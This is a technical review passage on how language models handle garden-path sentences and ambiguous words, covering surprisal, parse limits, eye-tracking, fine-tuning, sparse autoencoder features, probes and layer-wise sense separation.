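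### Limiting the number of parses

Language models might underestimate the difficulty of garden-path sentences because they keep more parses than people do. If a reader has dropped the correct parse and a model has kept it, the disambiguating word should surprise the reader much more. Timkey and colleagues tested this explanation by limiting the number of parses a model could keep.

For this they used recurrent neural network grammars, which predict a sentence's structure along with its words, because GPT-2 has no explicit parses to remove. These models build a parse step by step by opening a phrase, closing a phrase or adding the next word, and each prediction depends on one particular parse of the preceding words. Both parts of the formula are therefore explicit: the weight of each parse and the probability of the next word given that parse.

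Even short sentences have too many possible parses to sum over, so the researchers kept only the most probable ones at each word and averaged over those. They tried 12 limits on the number kept, between 1 and 1,000. They trained 20 models, half of them on 100 million words chosen to resemble what children hear and read. The models were good parsers. On a standard test, the two types trained on this text scored 0.92 and 0.89, compared with 0.95 for a leading parser.

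As the explanation predicts, keeping fewer parses generally made the garden-path effect larger. The effect was largest with two to ten parses, because the correct parse was then more likely to drop out before the disambiguating word. Keeping only one parse was the exception and gave the smallest effect. That parse was usually so poor, in the ambiguous and control sentences alike, that the disambiguating word was about equally surprising in both.

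The number of parses is not the number of readings in the sense that matters here. Two parses can both treat "fed" as the main verb and differ only in whether they expect a prepositional phrase after "the lamb". It was common for all 1,000 parses to have the wrong reading. So Timkey and colleagues added two conditions in which they controlled the readings directly:

- In the forced condition, they sorted the 1,000 parses by hand and calculated surprisal only from those with the first, incorrect reading.
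- In the fully parallel condition, they made sure that the correct reading was available. They replaced the ambiguous verb with an unambiguous one, such as "sent" with "given", and collected the parses of the new sentence. Then they put the original verb back and added these parses to the set. The model still determined how much weight each parse received.

The effect was larger in the forced condition than in the fully parallel one, but both fell short of the human effect by orders of magnitude. In the forced condition, the correct reading is gone, so the surprisal of the disambiguating word depends only on its probability given the wrong reading. The word is ungrammatical under that reading, but the models still gave it too high a probability to produce an effect as large as the human one, so no other method of choosing which parses to keep could fix the shortfall.

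In the invented example, dropping the subject reading raises the effect from 3.3 to 8.2 bits. At 2 milliseconds per bit, this increases the predicted delay from about 7 to 16 milliseconds. A delay of 300 milliseconds would need an effect of 150 bits, meaning that the words were over 10⁴⁵ times less probable in the ambiguous sentence than in the control.

This also makes it hard to infer a model's readings from its surprisal. These models produced small garden-path effects even when the researchers had removed every parse with the correct reading, so a small effect does not by itself show that a model kept that reading. GPT-2's 4 bits could mean either that it had kept the correct reading with a low weight, or that it had lost that reading but still did not give the disambiguating word a very low probability.

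Results for ordinary sentences suggested a higher limit. Surprisal predicted their reading times better when the models kept more parses, with little improvement beyond about 25. If people could keep only a fixed number of parses, the same limit should work best for both ordinary and garden-path sentences.

### Slow reading and rereading

If the number of parses doesn't explain the gap, people may be doing something at the disambiguating word that surprisal doesn't measure. Key presses can't identify it, because a long pause may include several processes. Timkey, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Eye movements reveal a dissociation between prediction and structural processing difficulty*, recorded the eye movements of 368 people reading the same sentences as whole lines of text, and compared the recordings with 409 sets of surprisal estimates from many kinds of language model.

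When people looked at the disambiguating word and then moved on to the next one, the ambiguity slowed them by 17 milliseconds, averaged over the three constructions, and GPT-2's surprisal predicted 12. But people were also 92 percent more likely to look back at earlier words than in the control sentences, and no model predicted an increase of more than 8 percent. When they did look back, they took 313 milliseconds longer to get past the disambiguating word than when they looked back in the control sentences. The largest prediction was 29 milliseconds.

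Assuming more time per bit of surprisal would not close this gap. The researchers compared words whose surprisal in GPT-2 fell in the same range, 12 to 15 bits, and measured the rereading that followed. Rereading averaged 802 milliseconds in ordinary sentences and 1,840 in garden-path sentences. No rule that assigns more time to more surprisal can fit both figures. Larger models predicted smaller effects, and limiting the number of parses again made little difference.

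The natural explanation is that people sometimes can't fit the word into any parse they have and go back to build a new one, which psycholinguists call reanalysis. This fits a serial parser well, but a parser that keeps a few parses would also need reanalysis whenever it had dropped the correct one. Human reading times are therefore a poor measure of how many readings a language model keeps. Much of the human delay seems to come from reanalysis, and a model's surprisal could be far too low to match that delay whether the model had kept one reading or ten.

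### Training a model to match readers

All these models had learned only to predict text. In *An Existence Proof for Neural Language Models That Can Explain Garden-Path Effects*, Yoshida, Isono and colleagues (2026) asked whether any neural language model could have surprisals that match the delays in human reading. They trained GPT-2 further on garden-path sentences to reduce the difference between people's reading times and the times its surprisals predicted. They tested it on sentences with different ambiguous verbs and different words in the critical region.

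For the smallest version of GPT-2, the predicted share of the human delay on these new sentences rose from 7 to 73 percent for MV/RR, from 19 to 83 percent for NP/S and from 15 to 73 percent for NP/Z, measured at the word after the disambiguating one. The model also ranked the three constructions in the same order as people did, which the original model had not. Training on MV/RR sentences alone raised the predicted delay for NP/S sentences from 9.6 to 51.5 milliseconds, so the model hadn't just memorised a pattern for each construction. Its predictions of reading times for ordinary texts improved too.

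Yoshida and colleagues also tried the method on relative clauses such as "the reporter that the senator attacked", but even the best model captured only 22 percent of the human effect. The difficulty of these clauses probably has more to do with memory than with prediction.

Matching the model to human reading times made it worse at predicting the next word. Its perplexity on a collection of stories, roughly the number of equally likely words it was choosing between at each step, rose from 53 to 80. The reading times also came from the key-press experiment, which doesn't separate slow reading from repair, so the result doesn't show that a single set of surprisals could predict both the short delays of people who read on and the long delays of people who looked back.

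Yoshida and colleagues think their own success raises a problem for surprisal theory. If researchers can train a model however they like, they might always be able to find one whose surprisals fit the reading times, and then no reading times could refute the theory. They suggest either restricting how the probabilities are obtained, for example by training only on realistic amounts of ordinary text, or requiring that the parses and their weights exist in the brain.

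The second suggestion also applies to language models. This training rewarded GPT-2 for high surprisal in the right places, which it could have produced by dropping the correct reading earlier, by treating ungrammatical words as less probable, or by some method that involves no readings. Yoshida and colleagues did not examine what had changed inside the network, so their result shows that surprisal can match human delays, but not which readings, if any, the model kept.

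### Separating the change of reading from the word

Part of the surprisal of "was" comes from the change of reading and part from the word itself. Zhou, Stanojević and Hale (2026), in *Syntactic Belief Update as the Driver of Garden Path Processing Difficulty*, argue that the first part explains why garden-path sentences are hard. Surprisal can be split as follows:

surprisal(w) = change in the weights + average surprisal of w under the new weights

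Here the Kullback–Leibler divergence measures the change in the readings' weights. It is the sum over readings of p × log₂(p/q), where q is a reading's old weight and p is its new one, and it is zero if no weight changes.

In the invented example, the weights move from 0.9 and 0.1 to 0.03 and 0.97, a change of 3.0 bits. The average surprisal of "was" under the new weights is 2.0 bits, and the two add up to the earlier total of 5.0 bits. In the control sentence, the comma has already settled the reading, so the change is zero and all 1.7 bits come from the word. The same split explains why "The dog chased the table" is more surprising than "The dog chased the cat" but no harder to parse.

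To measure the change on real sentences, Zhou and colleagues trained a parser that gives probabilities to complete grammatical trees when it can see only the first words of a sentence. It knows how many words are still to come, as did the participants in the key-press experiment, who saw a dash for each hidden word. The researchers calculated how much the probabilities of the trees changed at each word, using a family of measures called Rényi divergences:

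D(p‖q) = 1/(α − 1) × log₂ Σ p × (p/q)^(α − 1)

As α approaches 1, this becomes the Kullback–Leibler divergence. Higher values put more emphasis on the most probable trees.

This was the only measure in the study that ranked the constructions correctly, with NP/S easiest and MV/RR hardest. Ordinary surprisal predicted about the same delay for those two. Higher values of α fitted the human data better, which may mean that people hardly consider improbable parses. But the measure underestimated the delays, even when the researchers fitted it directly to the garden-path sentences. It was also no better than the alternatives at explaining why some sentences are harder than others of the same construction.

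Belief update is closer than surprisal to what researchers studying rival readings want to measure, because it depends on how the weights of the readings change. However, Zhou and colleagues got those weights from a parser they had trained on grammatical trees. An ordinary language model doesn't output the weights of its readings, if it has any, so researchers have to estimate them another way.

### Estimating the weights from completions

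A model's completion of an ambiguous sentence usually shows which reading it follows. "Even though the band left the party" can continue with "I stayed", which makes "the party" the object of "left", or with "went on for another hour", which makes it the subject of the main clause. In *The Language Model Understood the Prompt was Ambiguous*, Aina and Linzen (2021) had GPT-2 and an older type of network, an LSTM, complete each prompt 100 times by randomly sampling words from the model's probabilities. They then used a parser to classify the completions and took the share with each reading as an estimate of the weight the model gave it.

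| Ambiguity | Example of a prompt | Reading counted | Mean share, GPT-2 | Mean share, LSTM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NP/S | The employees understood the contract | "The contract" is a subject | 0.27 | 0.19 |
| NP/Z | Even though the band left the party | "The party" is a subject | 0.03 | 0.04 |
| Noun/verb | Mary thinks that the pants suit | "Suit" is a verb | about 0.4 | about 0.4 |

Aina and Linzen conclude that language models can follow several analyses at once. Their results support this much better for some ambiguities than for others. In NP/Z prompts, the subject reading had almost no weight. If its true weight were 0.03, there would be about a 5 percent chance that none of 100 completions would show it. Some NP/S prompts, however, favoured the subject reading. The noun/verb shares varied so widely between prompts that the average describes few of them well.

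In NP/S sentences, the garden-path effect in surprisal was smaller when more completions had shown the correct reading, as the formula predicts. The correlations were −0.70 for GPT-2 and −0.81 for the LSTM. The formula also predicts effects of about 1.9 bits for NP/S, with a weight of 0.27, and 5.1 bits for NP/Z, with a weight of 0.03. This fits the finding of Yoshida and colleagues that the original GPT-2 predicts longer delays for NP/Z than for NP/S.

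This agreement is weaker evidence than it seems, because both methods use the same output probabilities. A model might have no reading of "the party" until it samples "went" as the next word, and then continue in a way that fits. Over 100 completions, it would still seem to have weighed two readings. The estimate also depends on how the researchers sample words. When Aina and Linzen excluded improbable words or made them rarer, as people often do to get better text, the subject reading's share in NP/S prompts fell from 0.27 to as low as 0.22 in GPT-2.

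Completions can reveal behaviour that researchers wouldn't have thought to test. When the prompt included the disambiguating word, both models nearly always switched to the correct reading. But some completions of NP/Z prompts were strange, such as "As the couple danced the tango began, the paparazzi swooned". The model seems to have treated "the tango" as the subject of "began" and also everything before the comma as one introductory clause. About 25 percent of GPT-2's completions and 8 percent of the LSTM's had this form, compared with 0.01 percent when the prompt also had a comma after the first verb. The formula has no term for such a blend, because each term belongs to a single complete reading.

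### Larger models and the possibility of a typo

Cao and Schuler (2025), in *Are Larger Language Models Better at Disambiguation?*, found that larger models recovered from garden paths less reliably than smaller ones in five model families, including GPT-2, Pythia and Llama 2. They used 30 prompts of a different type, such as "The householder told the builder that he had arranged to pay that the bill". At first, "that he had arranged to pay" seems to be what the householder said. The second "that" shows that this clause describes the builder, whom the householder had arranged to pay, and introduces the actual message. A correct completion therefore needs a verb for "the bill", as in "was fair".

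Each model completed every prompt 50 times, and larger models produced fewer grammatical completions. They tended to continue with phrases like "in two weeks", as if the householder had arranged to pay the bill. In another test, Cao and Schuler had the models choose between "himself" and "herself" when only one fitted the correct reading. Larger models again did somewhat worse, but the trend was weak.

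Larger models may fail here because they pay more attention to the beginning of the sentence and treat the second "that" as a typo, rather than because they are worse at grammar. Cao and Schuler checked this with "The householder had arranged to pay that the bill", which has no obvious grammatical completion. Larger models more often continued as though "that" were not there, while smaller ones more often ignored the beginning and treated "the bill" as the start of a new clause. So a smaller model can complete the original prompt grammatically without having resolved the ambiguity. Cao and Schuler warn that the trend might reverse in models larger than the ones they tested, and today's leading models are far more capable than Llama 2.

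If models allow for typos, the formula needs another reading, in which the writer made a mistake. In "After the politician signed the bill was", for instance, the writer may have left out "it" before "was". Suppose a model has lost the subject reading entirely but gives this error reading a weight of 0.02, and "was" has a probability of 0.2 under it. The surprisal of "was" is then 7.6 bits instead of 10.0. Real text contains many missing words and commas, so this may partly explain why models give ungrammatical words such high probabilities. A model would also be able to give "was" a higher probability without having kept the reading that makes the sentence grammatical.

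## Are both parses of an unfinished sentence present in the activations?

Surprisal at "was" can't show whether a model had kept the subject reading of "After the politician signed the bill". That requires examining the activations while the sentence is still ambiguous. Hanna and Mueller did this with sparse autoencoder features and a probe, and concluded that language models represent both readings at once. They have good evidence that features for each reading influence the model's predictions, but weaker evidence that both readings are present in the same sentence. Later studies haven't settled whether they are.

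### Finding the features behind a preference

Hanna and Mueller studied Pythia-70m (70 million parameters, six layers) and Gemma-2-2b (2.6 billion parameters). They adapted 72 garden-path sentences, 24 for each of the three constructions (NP/Z, NP/S and MV/RR), and cut each off before the disambiguating word. For every fragment, they wrote two unambiguous versions with the same number of tokens, such as those with "rejected" and "arrived".

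To measure which reading a model preferred, Hanna and Mueller compared the probability of "was" with that of a comma (for NP/Z) or a full stop (for the others). Pythia-70m preferred the object reading of the NP/Z fragments but the subject reading of NP/S fragments such as "The guitarist knew the song", which can continue with "was too long". Changing the verb moved the preference in the right direction, but not always far enough. Even with "arrived", which takes no object, the preference for the comma fell only to about zero. They point out that writers would normally put a comma after "arrived", and the models do prefer "was" when that comma is present. They left the MV/RR fragments out of their later analyses because both measured continuations had low probability.

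Hanna and Mueller then searched for the features that cause these preferences. Setting each feature to zero in turn and measuring how much the preference changes would take too long, because each of Pythia's autoencoders has 32,768 features. They instead used attribution patching, which estimates the change by multiplying the feature's activation by the slope of the preference (how fast the preference changes with that activation). If a feature has an activation of 0.5 and the slope is 0.4, the estimated effect of removing the feature is 0.2. The slope can vary between zero and the actual activation, so they averaged it over several points in that range. In Pythia, they kept the features with an estimated effect above 0.1. These features and the connections between them form a circuit, the part of the network that is supposed to account for the behaviour.

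Hanna and Mueller labelled each feature by hand from the texts that activated it most. The great majority were simple word detectors in the earliest layers. Some of these affected the preference for no obvious reason, such as a feature for "the", a word that fits both readings equally well. Later layers contained grammatical features. One was active on object nouns and on nouns in prepositional phrases, and another on the subjects of embedded clauses, such as "complaint" in "determine if a complaint has merit". The effects of these features matched their labels, with subject features favouring "was" and object features favouring the comma or full stop.

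### Switching the features

To test whether the grammatical features control the preference, Hanna and Mueller changed them while the model was running. In the NP/Z fragments, they tried to force the subject reading by setting the subject detectors to 2.0 and the object detectors to zero at "bill". They also set the clause-end detectors to 2.0 at "signed" and zero at "bill", as if the first clause had ended at the verb. "Was" then became more probable than the comma. In the NP/S fragments, they forced the object reading instead, and the full stop became more probable than "was". Changing the same number of randomly chosen features had no effect.

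These interventions also worked on nearly 16,000 sentences from the benchmark that Huang and colleagues used, so the features aren't limited to the few fragments in which Hanna and Mueller found them. The NP/Z preference also reversed in Gemma. The NP/S result is harder to interpret because the intervention made a full stop more likely than "was" but left both unlikely. The probability of a full stop rose from 5 in a million to 4 in a thousand, while that of "was" ended at one in a billion. Hanna and Mueller think other continuations had probably become more likely than both, so the intervention may have disrupted Gemma's processing rather than switched it cleanly to the object reading.

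Forcing a feature to 2.0 doesn't show what it was doing beforehand, especially as 2.0 is about five to seven times the average activation that Hanna and Mueller report for such features. The feature search is more informative because it estimates the effect of removing a feature that is already active. For the subject features, it estimates that removal would shift the preference away from "was" and towards the comma. This is the study's best evidence that the less preferred reading affects Pythia's predictions while the sentence is still ambiguous. But the estimate is approximate and covers only the difference between the two continuations, so removing a subject feature might mostly make the comma more likely, with little effect on "was".

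### Features for both readings

Hanna and Mueller's evidence for two simultaneous readings is the mean activations of 0.27 to 0.41 for grammatical features in the last three layers of Pythia-70m. More than half of the features for each reading were active on the ambiguous fragments of both constructions. They consider this meaningful because such features are inactive on almost all inputs.

The feature selection method makes this result less surprising than it seems. Attribution patching multiplies a feature's activation by a slope, so a feature that stays at zero gets an estimated effect of zero and can't enter the circuit. Every feature in the test must therefore have been active on at least some of the same ambiguous fragments. Finding features for both readings is still interesting. A fairer test would find subject and object features using only unambiguous sentences, then check whether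 both kinds are active on ambiguous ones.

It would also help to compare the activity of the same features on the unambiguous fragments. If the subject features are just as active at "bill" after "rejected", which rules out the subject reading, their activity after "signed" doesn't show that the model is considering that reading. Similarly, the clause-end feature may represent only the possibility that the clause ends at "bill", rather than the object reading in particular. It is active wherever a clause could end, and after "signed" one could end at "bill" whichever reading the model favours.

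The averages also don't show how often the two readings occur together. If both averages are above one half, some fragments must activate features for both readings, but there may be only a few. For example, if the average is 55 percent for each reading, three of the 24 fragments could activate all the features for both while the other 21 activate features for only one. Counting the active features of each kind at "bill" separately for each fragment, and doing the same for the versions with "rejected" and "arrived", would show how often both readings are present.

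Even if both kinds of feature were active in most fragments, this wouldn't show that the readings compete. Hanna and Mueller acknowledge that they didn't test how their features affect one another, such as whether one suppresses another.

### How much of the behaviour the circuits explain

A circuit is useful only if it accounts for most of what the model does. Hanna and Mueller measured this with a quantity called faithfulness:

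faithfulness = (preference with only the circuit − preference with no features) / (preference of the full model − preference with no features)

Here the preference is the difference between the model's scores for the two continuations before the softmax, and the result is averaged over sentences. The ideal value is 1. If the full model's preference for the comma is 2 points and removing all the features reduces it to zero, a circuit with a preference of 0.4 points has a faithfulness of 0.2.

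| Model | Construction | Features in the circuit | Faithfulness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-70m | NP/Z | 65 | 3.48 |
| Pythia-70m | NP/S | 155 | 0.20 |
| Gemma-2-2b | NP/Z | 182 | 0.23 |
| Gemma-2-2b | NP/S | 179 | 0.07 |

None of the values is close to 1, even though Hanna and Mueller included all the features of the earliest layers in the calculation. Three of the circuits reproduce less than a quarter of the full model's preference. Pythia's NP/Z circuit produces more than three times the full model's preference, so features outside the circuit must normally reduce it.

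The interventions show directly that the chosen features can change the output, even if the circuit is incomplete. But if the circuit leaves out features that restrain Pythia's preference, we can't tell from the remaining ones how strongly it represents each reading. Hanna and Mueller could get close to a faithfulness of 1 by including many hundreds of features for Pythia and over a thousand for Gemma. They couldn't label that many by hand, and the automatic labelling methods they tried tended to describe word meanings and miss grammatical patterns. Better automatic labels would help. Another option is to replace a model's whole vector at a word, which changes all its features at once and needs no circuit.

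### A probe for unfinished parses

Hanna and Mueller's other test uses a probe developed for GPT-2 in *Probing for Incremental Parse States in Autoregressive Language Models* (Eisape, Gangireddy and colleagues, 2022). Most earlier parsing probes were designed for complete sentences. Eisape and colleagues first tried one of these, which treats words as grammatically linked if their vectors are close together in a suitable space. In "Even though the band left the party", it placed "party" near "left", as the object reading requires. When the next word was "went", the vector at "went" was closer to "party" than the vector at "left" was, so the probe produced the subject parse. The vectors at "left" and "party" hadn't changed. A model can therefore arrive at the right parse by producing a suitable vector at the disambiguating word, whether or not it had already represented that parse.

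This method can't represent a parse with parts still missing, and it gives no probabilities. Eisape and colleagues therefore based their new probes on a parser that reads from left to right and keeps the pieces of the sentence it has put together so far on a stack. At each step, the parser makes the top piece depend on the one below it, makes the lower piece depend on the top one, or leaves both alone and reads another word. The most successful probe receives GPT-2's vectors for the main words of the top two pieces and estimates the probability of each action. Eisape and colleagues trained it on the Penn Treebank, a collection of sentences with hand-checked parses.

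Eisape and colleagues then used the probe to edit GPT-2's vectors. They adjusted the vectors in small steps so that the probe gave one parse a higher probability, and measured whether the matching continuation became more likely. It did in several layers. The largest effect was in layer 2 of the smallest GPT-2, where continuations that fit the subject reading became about eight times as likely on average. (A factor of eight is 3 bits. The paper also gives it as 3 nats, which would be a factor of 20.) Two other probe designs didn't produce the expected changes. Eisape and colleagues describe their effects as small in absolute terms and warn that the choice of probe may still confound the results. Like the forced features in Pythia, the edits may add something that GPT-2 wasn't already representing.

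Hanna and Mueller trained the same kind of probe on Pythia-70m, although they doubt that language models parse with a stack. They gave it the vectors at the verb and the final noun, and counted a link between "signed" and "bill" as the object reading and no link as the subject reading. The probe favoured the object reading for NP/Z and the subject reading for NP/S, in line with Pythia's own preferences. It gave both readings moderate probability in every layer except the last, where it worked poorly in general.

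### Whose uncertainty does the probe express?

These divided probabilities may reflect the probe's poor fit rather than any uncertainty in Pythia. Hanna and Mueller checked this by running the probe on their unambiguous fragments. It usually gave the right reading the higher probability, but in most cases it also gave some to the reading that the verb excludes. They conclude that the probe is somewhat less sensitive than Pythia's own output to which parses are possible.

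Only the difference between ambiguous and unambiguous fragments is therefore informative. Suppose the probe gives the subject reading 0.30 after "signed" and 0.25 after "rejected" (these numbers are invented). Most of the 0.30 would then be unrelated to the ambiguity. This control is imperfect, because a model may allow for missing words and other mistakes. If Pythia gives some weight to an ungrammatical parse of "rejected the bill", a nonzero value from the probe would be correct.

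The probe's actions also don't correspond exactly to the two readings. Leaving "bill" unlinked is right on the subject reading, but it can also be right on the object reading if the object isn't finished. One of Eisape and colleagues' test sentences begins "Even though the band left the party that was raging". Here "the party" is the object of "left", but the parser has to wait before linking them, because it can't attach "that was raging" to "party" once "party" is linked to "left". A good probe should therefore sometimes predict no link even after "rejected the bill". Some of the probability that Hanna and Mueller assign to the subject reading probably belongs to longer objects, so a probe that predicts the noun's final role would be a better test.

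Another reason for caution is that the probe gave divided probabilities even when Hanna and Mueller applied it to the embeddings, the vectors with which the network starts. Embeddings depend only on the individual words, so Pythia can't have parsed anything at that stage. The probe must have derived the divided probabilities from the words themselves, and those in later layers could have the same source.

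The probe draws on some of the features that influence Pythia's output. Hanna and Mueller used attribution patching to find the probe's most important features and compared them with those in the circuits. In layers 3 and 4, which contain grammatical features, 35 to 45 percent of the circuit's features were also among the most important ones for the probe. For random features, the overlap would be close to zero. The overlap was highest in the embeddings, at 60 to 80 percent. This overlap makes it unlikely that the probe relies only on information that doesn't affect Pythia's output. It also means the probe and the feature counts aren't independent evidence for two readings, since the same features partly determine both.

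If the divided probabilities reflect Pythia's own uncertainty, the probe should give the subject reading more weight in fragments that Pythia more often completes with that reading. Researchers can estimate how often it does so by sampling completions, as Aina and Linzen did. They could also compare the probe with Zhou and colleagues' parser, which would give an outside estimate of how ambiguous each fragment is. Hanna and Mueller report only averages, so their results don't show whether the probe would pass either test.

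### Separating what the context predicts

An ordinary sparse autoencoder analyses the vector at each position separately, as if what a model represents at one word had no connection with what it represented just before. Lubana, Rager and colleagues (2025), in *Priors in Time*, found that the vectors are in fact closely related. Earlier vectors could account for up to 80 percent of the variance in the current one when the context was 500 tokens long. Lubana and colleagues, who include Mueller, therefore developed temporal feature analysis, which splits each vector in two:

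vector = predictable part + novel part

An attention layer constructs the predictable part of an activation from earlier positions, and a sparse autoencoder represents the remaining, novel part. In stories, the predictable part changes slowly and stays similar within an event, while the novel part changes with the individual words.

Lubana and colleagues tested the method on a middle layer of Gemma-2-2b with garden-path sentences such as "The old man the boat". Readers first take "the old man" as a noun phrase, but "man" is the verb, so the sentence means that old people crew the boat. The researchers had GPT-5 write 50 such sentences and paired them with 50 unambiguous ones such as "The sailors man the boat". They then measured how similar the representations of the subject, verb and object were to one another.

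These similarities were almost the same in the ambiguous and unambiguous sentences for the predictable part, but changed greatly for the novel part and for ordinary sparse autoencoders. When Lubana and colleagues grouped the words of a sentence by similarity, ordinary autoencoders produced groups that matched the misleading parse, while the predictable part produced groups that matched the correct one.

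Lubana and colleagues argue that the correct parse can't be identified before the object arrives, so the model has to store all the valid parses in the same representation. They take the stable similarities as a sign that the predictable part does this. But a representation with no grammatical information, only the general topic for example, could be equally stable. The grouping of the words counts against that explanation, but it includes the vectors at "the boat", which the model computes after the evidence has arrived. The vector at "man" is the same in "The old man smiled", where "man" is a noun, so it can't show on its own which parse is correct. The grouping may therefore reflect what Gemma computes at "the boat" rather than two parses already stored at "man".

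A more direct test would look at the predictable part at "man" alone. If it contains both parses, it should share one component with "man" in "The sailors man", where it is a verb, and another with "man" in "The tall man", where it is a noun. Researchers could then remove each component and see which continuations become less likely. Lubana and colleagues replaced the predictable part in a different task, in which Gemma learned a network of connections between words from a long list. This changed Gemma's next-word predictions as expected for four of the nine words. They report no such intervention on garden-path sentences.

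The results from Lubana and colleagues raise a doubt about the features Hanna and Mueller used. If ordinary autoencoders mainly capture local cues, a count of active features could underestimate a reading that depends on earlier context. How far this applies to the NP/Z and NP/S fragments is unclear, because Lubana and colleagues used a different kind of ambiguity.

### Larger models

Hanna and Mueller report the feature counts and probe results only for Pythia-70m, a very small model by current standards. *Language Models Keep Abandoned Analyses* (Ding, 2026) studies NP/Z sentences in 24 models with up to 70 billion parameters. Most of the paper concerns what happens after the disambiguating word, but one experiment examines the ambiguous noun itself. In seven models, Ding trained a probe on sentences without commas to distinguish objects, such as "the deer" in "While the man hunted the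 deer it ran into the woods", from subjects, such as "the deer" in "While the man slept the deer ran into the woods". The probe identified the role correctly 96 to 99 percent of the time on versions with commas.

This probe predicts the noun's role directly, so it avoids the problem of unfinished objects. It also shows that a clear signal of the object reading isn't limited to very small models. But it doesn't test whether the subject reading is present too. At "deer", the model hasn't yet processed "it", so in Ding's training sentences "hunted the deer" is the ambiguous fragment, labeled "object". The probe learned to separate ambiguous nouns from clear subjects, which it could do almost perfectly whether the models represented only the object reading or gave it a weight of 0.8 and the subject reading 0.2.

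Ding also replaced the whole vector at the noun with one from a sentence where a comma made "the deer" the subject. This changes every feature at once, so it doesn't rely on the incomplete circuits. In the two largest models, it removed almost all of the object reading's influence on later sentences. Changing only the direction that separates objects from subjects had much less effect, and the effect was larger than that of changing random directions in only three of seven models. Noun roles therefore seem to be spread over several directions, which could be one reason small sets of subject and object features explain so little of a model's preference.

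Timkey and colleagues cite both Hanna and Mueller and Eisape and colleagues as evidence that ordinary language models keep several parses, but add that how many they keep is poorly understood. An experiment on a large model could help by training one detector for objects and another for subjects, using only verbs like "rejected" and "arrived" that allow a single parse. If the model holds both parses of "signed the bill", each detector should respond more strongly to that phrase than it does when the verb rules out its reading. Researchers could then remove each signal separately to check that it affects the continuation that fits its parse.

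## At which layers do the senses of an ambiguous word separate?

Unlike the parse of an unfinished sentence, the sense of an ambiguous word is often clear from earlier words, as in "the river bank", so a model can settle it within the layers at a single position. In three models from different developers, the vectors for two senses of a word are furthest apart in the middle layers and move partly back together in the late layers. But most of this research compares contexts that already settle the sense, so it measures how far apart the senses end up without testing whether the model represented both first.

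### How context pulls the senses apart

A model looks up the input vector for "current" by token, so it starts with the same vector whether the text is about electricity, oceans or bank accounts. The measuring method in *Technical Manual for a Toolkit for Measuring Contextual Individuation* (Marques, Heitmann and colleagues, 2026) relies on this fact. Any difference between the vectors in later layers must come from the surrounding words, apart from any effect of position.

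Attention brings in that context. Each attention layer has several heads that work in parallel. In "She liked the marinated lamb", a head at "lamb" computes a score for each position up to and including "lamb", and the softmax function turns these scores into weights. The head then adds a weighted sum of information from those positions to the vector at "lamb". If most of the weight falls on "marinated", the vector moves towards the food sense. In "She liked the friendly lamb", the same head could move it towards the animal sense.

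Early work on BERT, a 2018 model that reads the words on both sides of each position, showed the senses separating gradually. Yun, Chen and colleagues (2021), in *Transformer visualization via dictionary learning*, found a direction for "left" in the sense of "departed". This direction was equally active for every use of "left" at the input, but by the fourth of twelve layers it almost separated the verb from the other uses.

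In *Start Making Sense(s)*, Rivière and Trott (2025) studied when the heads responsible for this develop. They used the Pythia models, whose developers saved copies throughout training, and 504 pairs of sentences like the two about lambs. People had rated how closely related the two uses of the word were in each pair. They measured how much of the variation in these ratings the distances between a model's vectors explained. At the end of training, the figure was 15 percent for the smallest model (14 million parameters), 52 percent for one with 410 million and 60 percent for the best, which had 6.9 billion. The comparable figure for agreement between people was 64 percent.

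Much of the improvement came suddenly, around steps 1,000 and 2,000 of a 143,000-step training run. By step 2,000 the smallest model was close to its final score, while larger ones continued to improve. During the same period, two heads in the third layer of the smallest model began to give a lot of weight to the word that settles the ambiguous word's sense.

These heads may do something simpler than disambiguation, since the clue comes immediately before the ambiguous word in all the test sentences. Rivière and Trott therefore tried phrases like "friendly sort of lamb". One of the two heads still attended to "friendly", but the other mostly attended to "of", so it seems to attend to whatever word comes just before the ambiguous one. The model with 410 million parameters had several heads that attended to the clue at a distance, and some that attended to it whether it was a noun or a verb.

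To test whether the heads matter, Rivière and Trott disabled them by setting the weights that direct their attention to zero. In the smallest model, the score fell by a larger share of its original value than when they disabled other heads in the same layer, a difference of about 21 percentage points. In the larger model, disabling the six most promising heads had a tiny effect on average and none in the layer that matched human ratings best. Other heads can probably do the same job. It is unclear whether any of these heads specialise in ambiguous words, because Rivière and Trott did not test unambiguous phrases like "marinated pork".

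### Furthest apart in the middle layers

*Divergent large language model predictions from convergent representations in ambiguous word pairs* (Scott, Pat and Liesaputra, 2026) tracks the senses of ambiguous words through every layer of GPT-2 Small (117 million parameters, 12 layers), Llama-3.2-3B (3 billion, 28 layers) and Qwen2.5-32B (32 billion, 64 layers). For each model, the paper uses about 160 sentence pairs with homonyms, whose senses are unrelated, and about 90 with polysemes, whose senses share an origin, such as "mouse" for the animal and the computer device.

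They compared the two vectors for each word by cosine distance, which is 0 if the vectors point in the same direction and 1 if they are at right angles. They also used the logit lens, which applies the model's output matrix to a vector after each layer as if that layer were the last. This gives a provisional prediction of the next word for each vector, and they measured the difference between the two predictions by Kullback–Leibler divergence.

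In a separate patching experiment, Scott and colleagues copied the vector from one sentence into the other and let the model finish its computation. They then counted how many of the model's ten most likely next tokens matched those for the sentence the vector came from. The table gives their results for homonyms. Distances are means for GPT-2 and medians for the other two models, and ranges cover the two directions of copying.

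| Model | Measure | Early layers | Middle layers | Late layers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Small | Cosine distance | 0.069 | 0.215 | 0.167 |
| GPT-2 Small | Share of top tokens matching after patching | 0.34 | 0.77–0.79 | 0.96–0.97 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | Cosine distance | 0.48 | 0.55 | 0.48 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | Share of top tokens matching after patching | 0.28–0.34 | 0.73–0.78 | 0.95–0.96 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | Cosine distance | 0.38 | 0.63 | 0.42 |
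| Qwen2.5-32B | Share of top tokens matching after patching | 0.23–0.24 | 0.66–0.69 | 0.95 |

In all three models, the distance peaks in the middle layers and then falls, though in Qwen it rises again in the last layer. But the predictions differ most in the late layers. In GPT-2, the mean divergence rises from 2.1 in the early layers to 10.7 in the middle and 16.5 at the end. It also rises steadily in Llama and Qwen. Polysemes follow the same pattern as homonyms.

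"Middle" is a loose term here, since it covers layers 15 to 48 in Qwen. Results from other studies also differ on the depth. Ma and colleagues (2025), whom Scott and colleagues cite, found that the best layer for separating senses depends on the model family. Liu and colleagues (2024) found that information about word meaning peaks around layers 6 to 8 of Llama-2's 32 layers. Minegishi, Furuta and colleagues (2025) report in *Rethinking Evaluation of Sparse Autoencoders through the Representation of Polysemous Words* that deeper layers and attention help distinguish senses.

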